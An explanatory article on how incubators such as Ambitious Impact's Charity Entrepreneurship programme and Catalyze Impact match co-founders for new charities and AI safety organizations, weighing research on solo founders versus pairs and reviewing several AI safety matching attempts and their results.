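# Co-founder matching in the incubation of AI safety organizations

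## How does an incubator match co-founders?

Co-founder matching is a structured process in which would-be founders meet, work together on trial tasks and choose whom to found an organization with. Its best-known user is the Charity Entrepreneurship Incubation Program, run by the nonprofit Ambitious Impact (AIM), which was formerly called Charity Entrepreneurship. The program has helped launch more than 50 charities since 2018 in global health, animal welfare and related fields. Catalyze Impact, another nonprofit, brought the method to AI safety, the field concerned with preventing severe harm from advanced AI systems.

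An AI safety organization can take several forms. A research nonprofit is funded mainly by grants and studies questions such as how to test AI models for dangerous behaviour. Other nonprofits work on policy, or build up the field by training people and bringing them together. A safety startup hopes to make AI safer by selling products or services, such as security tools or tests of AI models. Alumni of programmes at GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, have launched the Safe AI Forum, which convenes international dialogues, and Trajectory Labs, which builds safety evaluations for the leading AI companies. Both examples come from GovAI's *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026), which advertises a salaried year for starting a similar organization. The startup form needs some justification, because customers may pay for things that don't make AI safer. Apart Research's *Can startups be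 impactful in AI safety* places its hope in companies that have deep technical knowledge, whose profits depend entirely on improving safety, and which do not compete with the labs building the most capable systems.

An incubator helps people create an organization that does not yet exist or has barely begun, while an accelerator speeds up one that already has founders and a plan. Co-founder matching happens mostly in incubators, because by the time a team reaches an accelerator its members have usually chosen each other. Constellation, an AI safety research centre, runs a residency of nearly six months that is an accelerator in this sense. Applicants explain what they are building and how they have tested the idea, and people who have not decided what to build cannot apply yet.

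### AIM's procedure

AIM's researchers look for cost-effective things that nobody is doing enough of, and AIM then recruits people to found charities that will do them. *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026), an interview with AIM's chief executive, Samantha Kagel, published by the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, describes this as the reverse of how most charities begin, which is with a founder who cares about a cause. Each year the researchers go through hundreds of ideas and recommend the best five or six, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Join Our Incubation Program*. Each recommendation comes with a report based on at least 80 hours of research. Participants therefore normally arrive without an idea or a partner and have to settle on both within a few weeks.

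AIM rejects most applicants before potential co-founders meet each other. In an online question-and-answer session, Charity Entrepreneurship (2022) said it received about 3,000 applications, most of them speculative. Two or three hundred came from relevant candidates, and perhaps 20 people got a place. Charity Entrepreneurship more generally describes a cohort as having 10 to 18 potential co-founders. In the newest round, applicants complete a short written form, a recorded interview, an hour-long live interview and two test tasks of about three hours each. The whole process takes no more than ten hours, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Launch a charity that could transform animal welfare*. Kagel told Coefficient Giving that AIM cares more about grit and a "dogged focus on impact" than about credentials. AIM also sets a minimum for people skills, though it expects one co-founder in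 a pair to be better at some things than the other.

Accepted participants start getting to know each other before the programme opens. They receive a 400-page handbook and discuss it in weekly video calls for about six weeks. The programme itself is eight weeks of full-time work. Charity Entrepreneurship's *How It Works* divides it into five weeks for finding a partner and an idea and three for writing a proposal together. The first three weeks are online and the next two are in London.

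During those five weeks, participants work in pairs on about two short projects a day, changing partners between projects. Each project is work that a new charity would need anyway. A pair might write a theory of change, which is an account of how the charity's actions lead to the result it wants, or draft a budget, a cost-effectiveness analysis, a first-year plan or a founders' agreement. AIM intends the projects to provide evidence on whether two people can work together, make participants more familiar with the ideas, and give them practice in the skills. Charity Entrepreneurship counts 42 partner projects in the whole programme. In a cohort of 18, each participant should therefore have time to work with all 17 others and return to a few favourites.

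Each week, every participant tells the staff which partners and ideas they currently prefer, and the staff use the answers to assign the next week's projects. Someone who liked working with a particular person on a particular idea can expect more of both. Participants also have group and one-to-one social calls with every potential co-founder, a weekly mentoring session with a senior member of staff, and conversations with people who founded charities through earlier rounds. The social calls cover things that a half-day working on a spreadsheet may not bring out, such as where someone wants to live or how long they plan to stay.

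Towards the end of the five weeks, each participant has a few favourite combinations of partner and idea. The two choices affect each other. Applicants often already prefer some ideas, and Charity Entrepreneurship's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns them that finding a suitable co-founder may change their preference. Staff then recommend teams, taking into account what the participants want and where they expect the most impact. AIM describes the process as driven by the participants, and formally the staff only advise. But AIM also decides which proposals to recommend to its funders, so its advice probably influences participants more than this formal role suggests.

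Kagel said in July 2026 that a common reason charities with sound ideas fail is that their co-founders break up or work together badly. AIM has therefore recently started trying to create more conflict between participants early in the programme, and watches how constructively they resolve it. It wants pairs that are going to split to do so quickly. This is a sensible response to a weakness of short trials, in which everybody is on their best behaviour, but Kagel gave no figures on whether it works.

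Once paired, the co-founders spend the last three weeks writing a real funding proposal, choosing a name, and starting on a logo and website. They then spend two more weeks on final corrections and the pitch. AIM sends the proposal to its seed network, a group of anonymous funders, who have a week to read it and question the founders. Charity Entrepreneurship puts the average grant at £100,000, and more recently gave a range of $150,000 to $190,000. The grant is meant to cover the first year. AIM says that about 95% of projects get seed funding, while Coefficient Giving puts the figure at roughly 85% of participants.

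AIM pays participants a stipend during the programme, most often $2,000 to $5,000 a month. Those who do not start a charity continue to receive it for two or three months (AIM's own pages differ) and get help finding other work. This support gives participants less reason to settle for a poorly matched co-founder.

AIM makes some exceptions to its rules. It occasionally accepts founders who bring their own idea, if they disclose it at the start and it meets the same standard of evidence as AIM's own ideas. For the September 2026 global health cohort, however, it took only applicants without an idea. When AIM considered recruiting a specialist for certain ideas, it expected to match that person with a generalist, but said it was open to a solo founder or to two specialists who suited each other very well. Kagel said that about a quarter of the organizations AIM launches depart from its initial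 guidance in some way, such as by launching with three founders.

### The February 2027 animal cohort

AIM is about to loosen the part of its model that it has held to most firmly, which is giving founders fully worked-out ideas. In its first round devoted entirely to animal welfare, announced in August 2026, researchers recommend "frontier problems" instead. These are areas where funders and industry want a solution and nobody has built one. One candidate is getting Asia's largest egg producers to adopt technology that determines a chick's sex inside the egg, so that they need not cull male chicks after hatching. Another is the welfare of honeybees, which has no dedicated organization. Founders who would rather have a specific idea can still choose from a few, and AIM says that the choice does not affect their application.

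The new timetable begins with a nine-week core programme, from 1 February to 5 April 2027, which participants are meant to finish with a co-founder and a plan. Three months of funded exploration follow, until 5 July, with a continued stipend and a grant that pays for expenses such as flights and contractors. The founders submit a proposal for seed funding only at the end of this period, to cover at least their first twelve months.

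In the standard programme, two people agree on a partner and a well-defined job at about the same time. In the animal round, they may commit to each other while they know only the problem, and then have to agree on what to do about it. This is harder for the pair, who may discover in May that they want to build different things. But they also work together for three months before the large grant, far longer than in any trial project. The exploration phase will also test the partnership, although AIM describes it only as time to develop and test an approach. There are no results yet, as AIM planned to make its offers on 14 December 2026.

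### Catalyze's 2024/25 programme

Catalyze Impact argued that AI safety had too few organizations and proposed an incubator modelled on AIM's Charity Entrepreneurship programme. Its *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program* described an early plan for up to 20 people to spend one month online and then two in person in London, starting in the first quarter of 2024. The pilot began in November 2024.

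In its call for applications, Catalyze Impact described three kinds of people it wanted. The technical profile has research or engineering experience and a good understanding of AI safety. The operational or entrepreneurial generalist knows about finance, law, hiring or systems, or has founded something before, and needs only a reasonable understanding of the field, about what an introductory course provides. The all-rounder has some of both. Catalyze said it would help form teams with both strong entrepreneurial know-how and technical knowledge, so the obvious match was a researcher with a generalist, and an all-rounder could fill either role. AIM also looks for partners who complement each other, but its participants do not have to divide into researchers and generalists, because AIM's research team has already done much of the specialist work.

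The first phase took place online in November and December. Participants tested their fit mainly through joint projects, in which they also developed proposals for research organizations. Towards the end, each participant decided whether to continue with their co-founder. Catalyze also assessed each pair, and a pair moved to the second phase only if both participants and Catalyze agreed. In January the remaining teams worked together in London on the first steps of building an organization and preparing to raise money. They had mentors, office hours with advisers and a stipend on request. They were also expected to keep stress-testing the partnership, which suggests that Catalyze did not regard the December decision as final.

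The largest difference from AIM is where the idea comes from. AIM provides a list, so two people who like working together can look for an idea on it that suits them both. Catalyze offered no list, and each participant had to bring a preliminary plan or research agenda or be willing to join someone who had one. A generalist who chose a particular researcher was therefore usually choosing that researcher's agenda too, and two researchers who each had an agenda would have had to merge them or give one up. The person with the agenda has also usually had it for much longer than their partner, and may find it harder to treat as shared.

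Catalyze Impact also handled funding differently. The nonprofit funding circle in its *AI Safety Seed Funding Network* considers three to six proposals per round, each for roughly $50,000 to $300,000. Members decide individually or leave the choice to independent experts. The programme was open to companies, so founders could also look for investors. Catalyze Impact later introduced eleven participating organizations, some of which had already received initial funding.

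| Programme | Who supplies the idea | Who picks the partner | How long the trial lasts | When money arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity Entrepreneurship, standard round | AIM's researchers, with rare exceptions | Participants, with staff advice | 5 weeks, then 3 on a joint proposal | Stipend from the start; seed decision about 2 weeks after the programme |
| Charity Entrepreneurship, February 2027 animal round | AIM supplies a problem and the founders a solution, or they take a ready idea | Participants, through joint projects | 9-week core programme, then 3 months of exploration | Stipend from the start; exploration grant from April; seed proposal in July |
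| Catalyze Impact, 2024/25 | One or both founders | Participants, subject to Catalyze's assessment of the pair | Online in November and December, then January in London | Stipend on request; seed funding when individual funders decide |

### Evenings, weeks and sprints

Several groups in San Francisco offer something much shorter. Akshyae Singh and three others hosted an evening called *AI Safety Co-Founder Matching*, where they planned to group people by experience and interest for about 15 two-minute conversations, then leave time to continue the promising ones. The event page showed 13 people going. Singh also co-hosted a later evening, attended by 50 people, for AI Safety Founders, a community for people starting organizations in the field. The hosts grouped attendees by the problem they were working on and welcomed startups, nonprofits and research organizations. AI Safety Founders also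 keeps a database of vetted founders looking for a partner, which founders can join without having an idea. These events and the database can introduce potential co-founders, but the pair have to test for themselves how they handle problems such as a budget that does not add up.

BlueDot Impact, which trains people for work on AI safety, tests potential co-founders but leaves them to find each other. Its *Incubator Week* is a five-day trial in San Francisco for two people who already know each other as friends, colleagues or early co-founders. They work on a real problem, talk to experts and may then pitch for a grant of up to $200,000, which BlueDot can pay within two weeks. The program only occasionally takes solo applicants. BlueDot advises people without a partner to consider past collaborators first, because they have probably already met the right person, and also points them to a matching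 database.

AI Safety Founders has now begun something closer to the full method, a two-week co-founding sprint in San Francisco. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026), posted by one of the organizers on 2 December, describes the preparations. The team had heard about its funding roughly a week before and had not yet designed the programme when it set out to launch it. The first two days of publicity brought five sign-ups, three of them spam. Emails to selected people worked much better, and the organizers ended up with 30 participants and had to turn good candidates away. AIM, by comparison, allows more than four months between opening applications for its animal round and making offers. A cohort recruited quickly can still be strong, partly because personal invitations screen candidates, but the organizers had only days to vet people whom they hope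 will spend years working together. The sprint was due to open on Thursday 3 December, and keesbrinkmans promised to share what the team learned. No report had appeared by 5 December, but any matches were very unlikely by the sprint's third day.

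## Why do incubators prefer pairs, and do pairs do better?

AIM spends more than half of its eight-week programme on matching, which makes sense only if having the right partner helps a founder a lot. It gives its reasons in Stadler's *How to Successfully Pick a Co-Founder*, a guide for people starting charities, and startup accelerators give similar reasons. These are sensible, but the evidence on whether pairs do better is mixed, and most of it comes from businesses.

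### The case for two founders

The most obvious advantage of a pair is a wider range of skills. A new charity has to raise money, hire people, keep accounts and measure its results, and few people do all of this well. Stadler suggests that a good nonprofit team often combines a background in research or programming with one in business or communications.

Catalyze Impact's plan to create more AI safety organizations by teaming researchers with generalists rests on a version of this argument. If few people both understand the problems and know how to run an organization, few will found one alone, and introducing researchers to generalists could lead to organizations that would not otherwise exist. This argument can hold even if pairs do no better than solo founders on average, as long as many of the people in the pairs would never have founded anything alone.

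AIM's experience supports the part of the argument about entrepreneurs. Joey Savoie, AIM's co-founder and its chief executive at the time, said in *AMA with Ambitious Impact’s Co-founder & CEO Joey Savoie* (2025) that academics had "categorically struggled" in the programme, while entrepreneurs had done very well. But AIM's founders can rely on its researchers' work, and a team that has to develop its own research agenda needs a researcher more.

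A second founder can also stop the first from making a bad decision. Stadler likes pairs with different temperaments, such as an enthusiast for new ideas and a sceptic who checks whether they are realistic. Checking ideas this way takes time. Todd Hall, who researches management at the University of Kansas, points out that solo founders can decide quickly and impose their vision on the company, which is a strong advantage if the vision is right. Hall also observes in the University of Kansas' *Entrepreneurs need partners unless solo founder has broad and deep experience* that most entrepreneurs believe their vision is right.

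Stadler also expects co-founders to make the daily work more fun and to help each other through the difficult parts, so that they are less likely to give up.

The last argument for pairs is continuity. *Solo founders are riskier*, published by the startup accelerator Techstars, describes a company as having a single point of failure if one person holds its vision, customer relationships and fundraising story. With two founders, one can carry on if the other burns out. This is in tension with the argument from skills, because the more two founders complement each other, the less able either is to do the other's job. A researcher whose operational partner leaves still has a research agenda but may not know how to run payroll.

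Stadler advises against having three founders in most cases, although all four arguments might seem to favour three over two. Three people bring more opinions and take longer to decide, and two of them may routinely outvote the third. A third salary is also hard to pay from a small first grant. The team may have to raise money when it should be testing its idea, or feel pressure to expand an unproven programme to justify its overheads. Stadler makes an exception for technology and pharmaceutical startups, which may need separate experts in business, technology and science. Some technical AI safety organizations may be closer to these startups than to an ordinary charity.

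Stadler does not treat having two founders as a scientific rule, and advises readers who can't find a good partner to start alone and bring someone in later. Stadler also mentions a New York University study in which solo founders outperformed teams. This is apparently *Sole Survivors*, the best-known challenge to the preference for pairs.

### Solo founders and teams in business

Greenberg and Mollick, in *Sole Survivors*, surveyed people who had raised money on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter between 2009 and May 2015. They emailed 65,326 project creators, and 7,788 completed the survey. The main analysis included only those who had set up a formal organization, which left about 3,500 ventures. Of these, 28% had one founder, 31% had two and the rest had more. Greenberg and Mollick asked whether each venture was still operating, and whether as a business or as a nonprofit or artistic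 project. They also asked about revenue, on a 12-point scale from nothing to over $10 million.

Greenberg and Mollick found that solo founders' ventures had about 54% lower odds of having stopped operating than those of teams of three or more, after adjusting for the founders' experience, the money they had raised, their industry and other differences. Pairs' ventures survived no better than those of larger teams. Solo founders also had higher revenue than pairs and about the same as larger teams, but the difference from pairs in average yearly revenue was only about a fifth of a point on the 12-point scale.

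Greenberg and Mollick's comparison doesn't show that the people in pairs would have done better alone. Founders choose whether to team up, and those who look for a partner may do so because they lack something the venture needs. Greenberg and Mollick call their study descriptive for this reason. The sample also includes only founders who had already raised money, so it leaves out solo founders who tried and failed. Greenberg and Mollick suggest that the solo founders in the sample had broad enough skills to manage alone, without the friction of disagreeing with a partner.

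Survival is also a poor measure of a charity's success. Kagel told Coefficient Giving that about a quarter of AIM's organizations shut down within two years, and thought the number could be higher. AIM wants a charity that misses its targets to close so its money and staff can go to something better. A solo founder may keep a mediocre organization going because it costs only one salary and there is no partner to argue for closing it, and this would count as a success in the Kickstarter data.

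Greenberg and Mollick found that the odds of running an ongoing nonprofit or artistic project were 42% lower for solo founders than for teams of three or more, and they were also lower than for pairs. This is weak evidence on whether a nonprofit with one founder is more likely to fail, because they compared these projects with all other outcomes, including successful businesses. Solo founders may simply have started fewer nonprofits, which is how the paper sums up the result.

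In *Lone genius or lonely fool?*, Hall and Travis Howell of Arizona State University started from the opposite finding, that solo founders usually do worse, and looked for exceptions. They used data from the accelerator Y Combinator and from Crunchbase, a large database of startups, and counted a company as successful if it was sold or listed on a stock market. Solo founders were at a disadvantage, but a smaller one if they had broad experience across business functions, deep expertise in one area, or both. People with both, such as an engineer who has gone on to manage projects, are said to have T-shaped skills.

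It is less clear how much T-shaped experience reduces solo founders' disadvantage. According to Arizona State University's *Do entrepreneurs really need a co-founder?* (2026), T-shaped solo founders can do as well as teams. The more cautious claim in the paper's abstract, that such experience "partially attenuated" the disadvantage, is probably safer. Hall would "absolutely" look for a partner before starting a company, and calls successful solo founders the exception.

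The two studies may disagree partly because they cover different kinds of venture. One person can often make and sell a product on Kickstarter, while founders who want to build a very valuable technology company have more to do and need investors. Investors' preferences could also explain some of the gap. Howell told Arizona State University that many venture capital firms have explicit policies of funding only companies with co-founders. A solo founder with an equally good company would then find it harder to reach a sale or a stock market listing. *Dynamic duos*, from Carta, which keeps ownership records for startups, reports that two-founder teams are the most successful at raising capital. Even so, solo founders started about 36% of the new companies on Carta in 2025, the same share as pairs.

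The more useful finding for an incubator is that someone who knows both a technical field and how to run an organization has less need of a partner. Catalyze's researchers and generalists mostly knew only one of the two, so they should gain more from being in a pair, provided that the pair lasts.

### When a co-founder leaves

Many pairs do not last. In *Cofounder Breakup Rates May Be Slightly Declining*, Walker (2026) analysed 18,920 American startups on Carta that began with two founders between 2016 and 2025 and had raised outside investment. Of those founded in 2017, 25.6% had lost a co-founder by their fourth year. Departures were most common in 2020–22 and seem to have fallen slightly since.

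An earlier analysis, Walker's *Cofounder Departure Rates by Year After Founding* (2025), counted founders instead of companies and included teams of three. Of the founders who started in early 2017, 17.1% had left within three years, compared with nearly a quarter of those who started in late 2021. Walker thinks the figures probably undercount disputes, because some disputes destroy the company. But people also leave for reasons unrelated to their partner, so the departure rate doesn't measure how often matches fail.

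To help pairs stay together, Charity Entrepreneurship's *How to Strengthen Your Co-Founder Relationship* recommends evenings together without talking about work, and a separate meeting, perhaps two hours a month, about how happy each founder is. It also recommends a written agreement on who does what, how the founders will settle disagreements and how much they expect to work. Having a partner takes this extra work, and pressure to find one can lead to a bad match. Howell describes an entrepreneur who took on a co-founder because everyone else in a shared office seemed to have one. The two turned out to have very different visions, and since both legally owned the company, they ended up in court.

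But a founder's departure can also be good for an organization. Spiro, a tuberculosis charity from AIM's programme, launched in November 2023 with two founders, one of whom has since left. Asked about the departure in mid-2026, Habiba Islam, who now runs Spiro, said that some of AIM's early charities kept the same two founders for a long time, but others had done really well with only one founder from the start. In several more, she said, one founder left after about two years, and this seemed to be the right decision. By then the organization no longer depended entirely on the pair, and a single leader could build a senior team. Some of these charities later appointed a second leader again.

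Islam had come to think that it is not always best for both founders to stay long term, and understood that AIM had adjusted its advice accordingly. These are one insider's impressions, without any numbers, but they suggest that a pair may be most valuable in the first year or two, when nobody else can share the work. Islam also acknowledged the disadvantages of leading alone, and listed Spiro's dependence on its chief executive among the risks for donors.

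In the same discussion, a coaching service that had worked with 40 or 50 charity founders reported that almost everyone thought, in hindsight, that their co-founder break-ups had happened too slowly. In nearly all the cases that seemed preventable, founders had kept their feelings to themselves until they resented each other, and the most agreeable people were at greatest risk. Founders who seek coaching may have had more trouble than most, but their experience supports AIM's recent attempt to bring out conflict early in the programme, since two very agreeable people could get through five weeks of trial projects without arguing.

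### Who should choose the partner and the idea?

Incubators that form teams have to decide how much to leave to the participants. *Organizing Entrepreneurial Teams* (Boss, Dahlander and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment on this with 939 students on a compulsory entrepreneurship course at a German university. The students worked in 310 teams, mostly of three. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups. One group chose teammates but was assigned an idea, another chose an idea but was assigned teammates, a third chose both, and the last chose neither.

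After 11 weeks, each team submitted slides pitching its business. Three evaluators from a pool of 40 entrepreneurs and investors scored each pitch without seeing the students' names. Compared with teams that chose neither their idea nor their members, teams that chose only their idea scored 0.40 standard deviations higher. Teams that chose only their members scored 0.20 higher, although this result was only marginally significant on the stricter of two tests. Teams that chose both scored 0.10 higher, a difference that could not be distinguished from chance. Each evaluator also had a fictional $1 million to invest. On average, they gave about $14,000 to teams that chose neither, $31,000 to those that chose only their idea, and $20,000 to those that chose both.

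Choosing an idea seems to have helped students partly because they found one that interested them, and choosing teammates seems to have helped partly because they picked people they already knew. Boss and colleagues suspect that teams that chose both became confident and complacent too early, and so failed to make the most of their idea.

This is awkward for incubators, since participants at AIM and Catalyze have a large say in both decisions. But the students chose their teammates in a hallway in about 30 minutes, with a bell every two minutes to make them talk to someone new. That is much closer to an evening of founder speed-dating than to AIM's weeks of joint projects. Incubator participants are also less likely to be old friends, so they may be less prone to this kind of complacency.

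The best results came from students who chose their idea and worked with assigned teammates. No incubator described above assigns partners outright, and that would be a lot to ask of founders, who may work together for years, while the students worked together for only 11 weeks. A more realistic lesson is that someone outside the pair should challenge its choices. AIM's staff can do this through their advice, and Catalyze could do it by refusing to let a pair continue. The experiment had no solo founders and ended with a pitch, so it can't show whether any of these teams would have built a better organization than one person alone.

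### AIM's record

Savoie estimated in September 2025 that about a third of AIM's charities become leaders in their field, compared with roughly a tenth of charities started through other incubators or by other founders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Savoie thought matching founders with each other and with ideas added a huge amount of value, and that training, mentorship and community helped charities avoid predictable mistakes.

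The comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from pairing. AIM's founders pass a demanding selection process, so they would probably do better than average wherever they worked. They also get a carefully researched idea, training and, in most cases, a seed grant. Founders elsewhere may have had none of this. To isolate the effect of a partner, AIM would have to give some solo founders the same support and compare them with pairs. It backs too few solo founders for a useful comparison, and those few may be people it thought unusually able to manage alone.

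Savoie admitted that AIM's reputation might leave its charities "a bit too advantaged", because a number of funders and talented job applicants are more excited about an AIM charity than about an identical one that has not been through the programme. An organization with easier access to money and staff is more likely to lead its field, even if its founders are no better matched than anyone else's. Savoie also did not define a field-leading charity or give a count of either group, so the two fractions are best read as an informed guess by someone with a stake in the answer.

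Savoie also said that, of everything AIM can track, the co-founders are easily the best predictor of how a charity turns out, ahead of the idea. This is a good reason to choose founders carefully, but it is not evidence for pairs, because the qualities Savoie listed were problem solving, grit and a drive to have an impact, all of which a person can have alone.

People who don't need a partner could also get some of the programme's benefits. *Why experienced founders should still consider incubators* was written by a member of AIM's community who had a fair idea of who their ideal co-founders would be, and who was attracted mainly by the chance to start a charity alongside several others and learn from them.

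AIM has also tried its approach on companies. *AIM's Founding to Give Program* (Baas, T.K. and Ambitious Impact, 2026) describes two cohorts of founders who promised to donate half of what they made from selling their companies. AIM selected 38 founders from more than 3,000 applications, and they launched 24 startups. AIM has not published how many of them founded alone, and we can't work it out from the totals, since a founder could have found a partner outside the programme or launched more than one company. Several founders went on to well-known accelerators, but AIM has decided to concentrate on nonprofits rather than run a third cohort.

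The main lesson for matching is that the programme was too broad. Baas and colleagues expect incubators for a single area, such as healthcare in India or faster clinical trials, would make it easier to match co-founders and introduce them to useful customers, advisers and investors. With 38 founders across two cohorts, someone who wanted to start a biotech company may have had only a few plausible partners.

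Baas also reported that, before the programme, the median founder estimated a 65–75% chance of founding something within three years without it. People may overestimate such chances, but many of these founders would presumably have started a company anyway. The programme helped them only to the extent that it improved their company or their choice of partner, which a count of startups launched doesn't measure.

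## What happened when AI safety programmes tried matching?

Before this December's sprint in San Francisco, at least three groups had tried to match founders in or near AI safety and described the results. Their efforts were small, and none of the groups compared its participants with similar people who didn't take part. Even so, their accounts are more direct evidence for this field than anything from Kickstarter or Carta.

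### The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project

The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project ran from April 2020 to May 2021 and tested ways to help people start organizations that would benefit humanity in the long term. It covered AI safety as well as biological risks, making civilization more resilient, and building the community of people who work on such problems. Jade Leung, Ben Clifford and Rebecca Kagan ran it with funding from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and spent about $300,000.

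The programmes began by asking who wanted to found an organization. Two surveys in June 2020 drew more than 250 responses, but fewer than 25 people had a strong record in both entrepreneurship and work on the long-term future. Catalyze later tried to address the same shortage by pairing researchers with generalists.

That autumn, ten people joined a ten-week fellowship and worked on it for an average of 16 hours a week. They arrived not committed to an idea and, unlike AIM's participants, had to find and test their own. They received weekly coaching and introductions to advisers. Some formed pairs. There were seven groups by the end, so if each fellow belonged to only one group, at least four were working alone.

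The groups could ask for up to $100,000. Two did not apply, and the evaluators rejected two others. Of the remaining three, Josh Jacobson got $53,000 for six months of research on practical ways to improve productivity and protect lives, such as cleaner air and preparation for nuclear war. One team was offered $30,000 to explore outreach for effective altruism, and one person was invited to apply for $16,000 towards a career change. The organizers expected neither to take the money. The fellowship, which cost about $80,000, had therefore led to one funded person, who was working alone. None of the three offers was for an AI safety organization.

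The organizers thought the funders did not fully trust the fellows to make their ideas work without supervision. They admitted that they had been too enthusiastic about the fellows and had not challenged them enough on the limits of their expertise. For a future version, they recommended more working hours, more attention to the social side and prioritizing co-founder matching. This advice is reasonable, but it rests on one cohort in which several things went wrong. A partner would have reassured the funders only by bringing expertise that the fellow lacked. The organizers also suggested recruiting more senior fellows or giving fellows ideas that somebody had already checked.

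In spring 2021 the project tried matching people to ideas instead of to each other. It picked 15 promising ideas and looked for a "patron" for each, a respected person who would advise whoever took it on. The organizers approached 50 potential founders. About 90% replied and 12 (24%) applied to lead a project, so finding willing founders was easier than the organizers had expected. But only one patron got as far as evaluating candidates. Some patrons lost enthusiasm, and many ideas turned out to need months of development, or more support than a project with an uncertain future could promise.

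The project closed soon afterwards, mainly because its own founders left. One had taken another job in 2020, and another was going to graduate school. The third did not want to be a solo founder, so having started with three did not keep the project going.

### The human-data startup

In April 2022 the AI alignment researcher Beth Barnes was looking for founders for a startup that would supply better human data for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Such data includes the ratings and written answers that researchers collect from people to train or test AI models. Barnes gave interested people a five-page description, and six of them set up their own matching process. Patrick (2022), one of the six, coordinated the process at first and later described how it went.

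The group asked Charity Entrepreneurship to run the process. Charity Entrepreneurship did not have the capacity, but Savoie gave advice and shared documents, and the group later used Charity Entrepreneurship's London office for a weekend.

The process took seven weeks, largely because many participants were not free to meet before mid-June. First, everyone filled in a form based on a standard list of 50 questions for potential co-founders, and discussed the answers in a call with each of the other five. No pair ruled itself out. Then, for five weeks, each participant worked with a different person each week for 45 minutes. They had no assignments ready, so the pairs wrote them for each other, and in the fifth week they planned the London meeting. By that meeting, any two of them had worked together for less than an hour as part of the process.

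In the first session of the weekend, two people said they were not considering founding the company at that point but were willing to help in other ways. A third wanted the group to consider a different startup idea, and a fourth arrived halfway through the second day because of a delayed flight. The participants wrote down whom they most wanted as a co-founder and revealed their answers at the same time. After the last round, three people still wanted to be founders, and two of them preferred the same person. That person held more conversations and then chose one of the two, mainly because they had worked together before.

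Afterwards, the participants rated each part of the process out of five. The form averaged 2.3, the one-to-one conversations in London 4.3, and the final narrowing-down 4.4. The online weeks got mixed reviews, though four of the six found them useful. With six respondents, one person changing an answer by two points would move an average by about 0.3, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the form and the conversations is much larger.

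The group had spent seven weeks learning about each other, but based its final choice on something two of them knew at the start. This is awkward for anyone designing trial projects. Maris Sala, another participant, thought that a few weeks on specific projects would have tested fit better than the form and the calls. One participant would have preferred people to contact each other without any formal process. Another found it surprisingly hard to invent artificial tasks that test the open-ended work a founder does. AIM partly avoids this problem by assigning real charity work.

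The pair spent about six weeks on the idea, mostly interviewing alignment researchers as potential customers, and then dropped it. This doesn't mean they were a bad match, since dropping a weak idea after six weeks is much better than raising money for it, and Patrick's account mentions no falling-out. But Siméon Campos, who also took part, thought the group had made a big mistake by choosing founders before interviewing customers or doing much research. Most participants had only a vague picture of the company they were offering to start. If one or two people had done the interviews first, the group might have dropped the idea before anyone had to choose a partner.

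### Catalyze's pilot

Catalyze Impact originally budgeted $635,000 for its programme. By spring 2024 it had raised about $130,000, which it said was enough for an adjusted version. More than 200 people applied to the pilot, according to Catalyze Impact (2025), and 11 organizations came out of it.

Participants estimated that the programme had sped up the founding of their organizations by about 11 months on average. After the online phase, 66% said their time in it had been at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done, and 85% said so after the London phase. Part of this increase may be because people whose match had failed in December were less likely to be in London to answer. Catalyze did not report how many people responded.

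The 11-month figure is the participants' own guess about how long they would have taken without help, and it covers everything Catalyze offered, including mentors, workshops and introductions to funders. Some participants also had other support. The founder of TamperSec, which makes security hardware for AI chips, had backing from three other programmes and funders, and had been working on it full-time since September 2024, two months before the pilot began. Catalyze published testimonials from four graduates, only one of whom mentioned co-founder matching as a reason for their progress. The others mostly credited advice, structure and contacts.

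Catalyze Impact names 16 founders in its announcement of the 11 organizations. Seven organizations have one founder, three have two, and one has three. The number of solo founders is surprising because the programme's first promise to applicants was a thorough test of co-founder fit, and it had planned to let people continue to London as pairs. Either Catalyze relaxed that rule or some pairs separated in London, and at least one pair did separate.

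An organization's only listed founder was not necessarily working alone. Live Theory, which is developing new research methods for AI safety, listed one founder but sought funding for about four researchers and developers who were already giving it much of their time. Teams with several founders may also have formed before the pilot. Netholabs, the organization with three founders, records the brain activity of mice to build models of whole brains. It was planning to open its third animal research facility at the time of the announcement, so its founders probably did not first meet online in November.

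The teams also looked less like researcher-generalist pairs than Catalyze had intended. Both founders of Wiser Human, which tests safeguards against misbehaving AI, came from digital risk management, although one also had a background in AI and the other in software and product management. The two founders of the AI Leadership Collective, which planned a fellowship for employees of leading AI companies, had industry experience in areas such as online safety and community building.

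### Targets and results

Before the pilot, Catalyze had published unusually specific targets. It later reported results that mostly measured something else.

| Target set before the pilot | What Catalyze reported in 2025 |
|---|---|
| At least 8 suitable researchers and 8 suitable entrepreneurs take part | Over 200 applicants and 11 organizations, with no breakdown of participants |
| At least three in five participants still work with a co-founder they found there, four months after the end | No figure |
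| At least 30% of organizations each raise over $1 million within a year | About $190,000, $110,000 and $15,000 for three organizations, within months of the programme |
| More than 80% of graduates would recommend the programme | 85% said their time was at least three times as valuable as the alternative |
| Participants meet an average of 20 people in the field whom they could ask for a favour | No figure |
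| Good research within two years, such as four papers at leading machine learning conferences | No figure, and the two years run until early 2027 |

The co-founder target is the most direct test of the matching, and the announcement gives a rough idea of whether Catalyze met it. Nine of the 16 named founders (56%) had a co-founder. Two of the solo founders later teamed up, which brings the total to 11 of 16 (69%). That is above the target of three in five, but only if every team met through the programme and was still together in June 2025. The target also covered all participants, including any who dropped out after the online phase and so were not in the announcement. The true figure was therefore probably lower than 69%, and could easily have been below the target.

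The funding target would have required four of the 11 organizations to raise more than $1 million by early 2026. The table covers only early funding from members of Catalyze's own network, so the organizations may have raised more elsewhere. But $1 million was a lot to expect when the nonprofit side of that network was considering proposals for no more than about $300,000. Catalyze had also set its targets for a larger programme than it could at first afford, so missing some of them would not be strong evidence against the programme.

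### Coordinal Research

The two solo founders who teamed up were Ronak Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau. The announcement listed them under separate organizations, Lyra Research and one still in stealth, but both were trying to automate AI safety research. They combined their work as Coordinal Research, which left ten separate organizations from the pilot. In a funding pitch, Coordinal said its team had formed during the incubator. Mehta was the graduate who credited the matching, and could not "imagine a scenario where Coordinal would exist without Catalyze".

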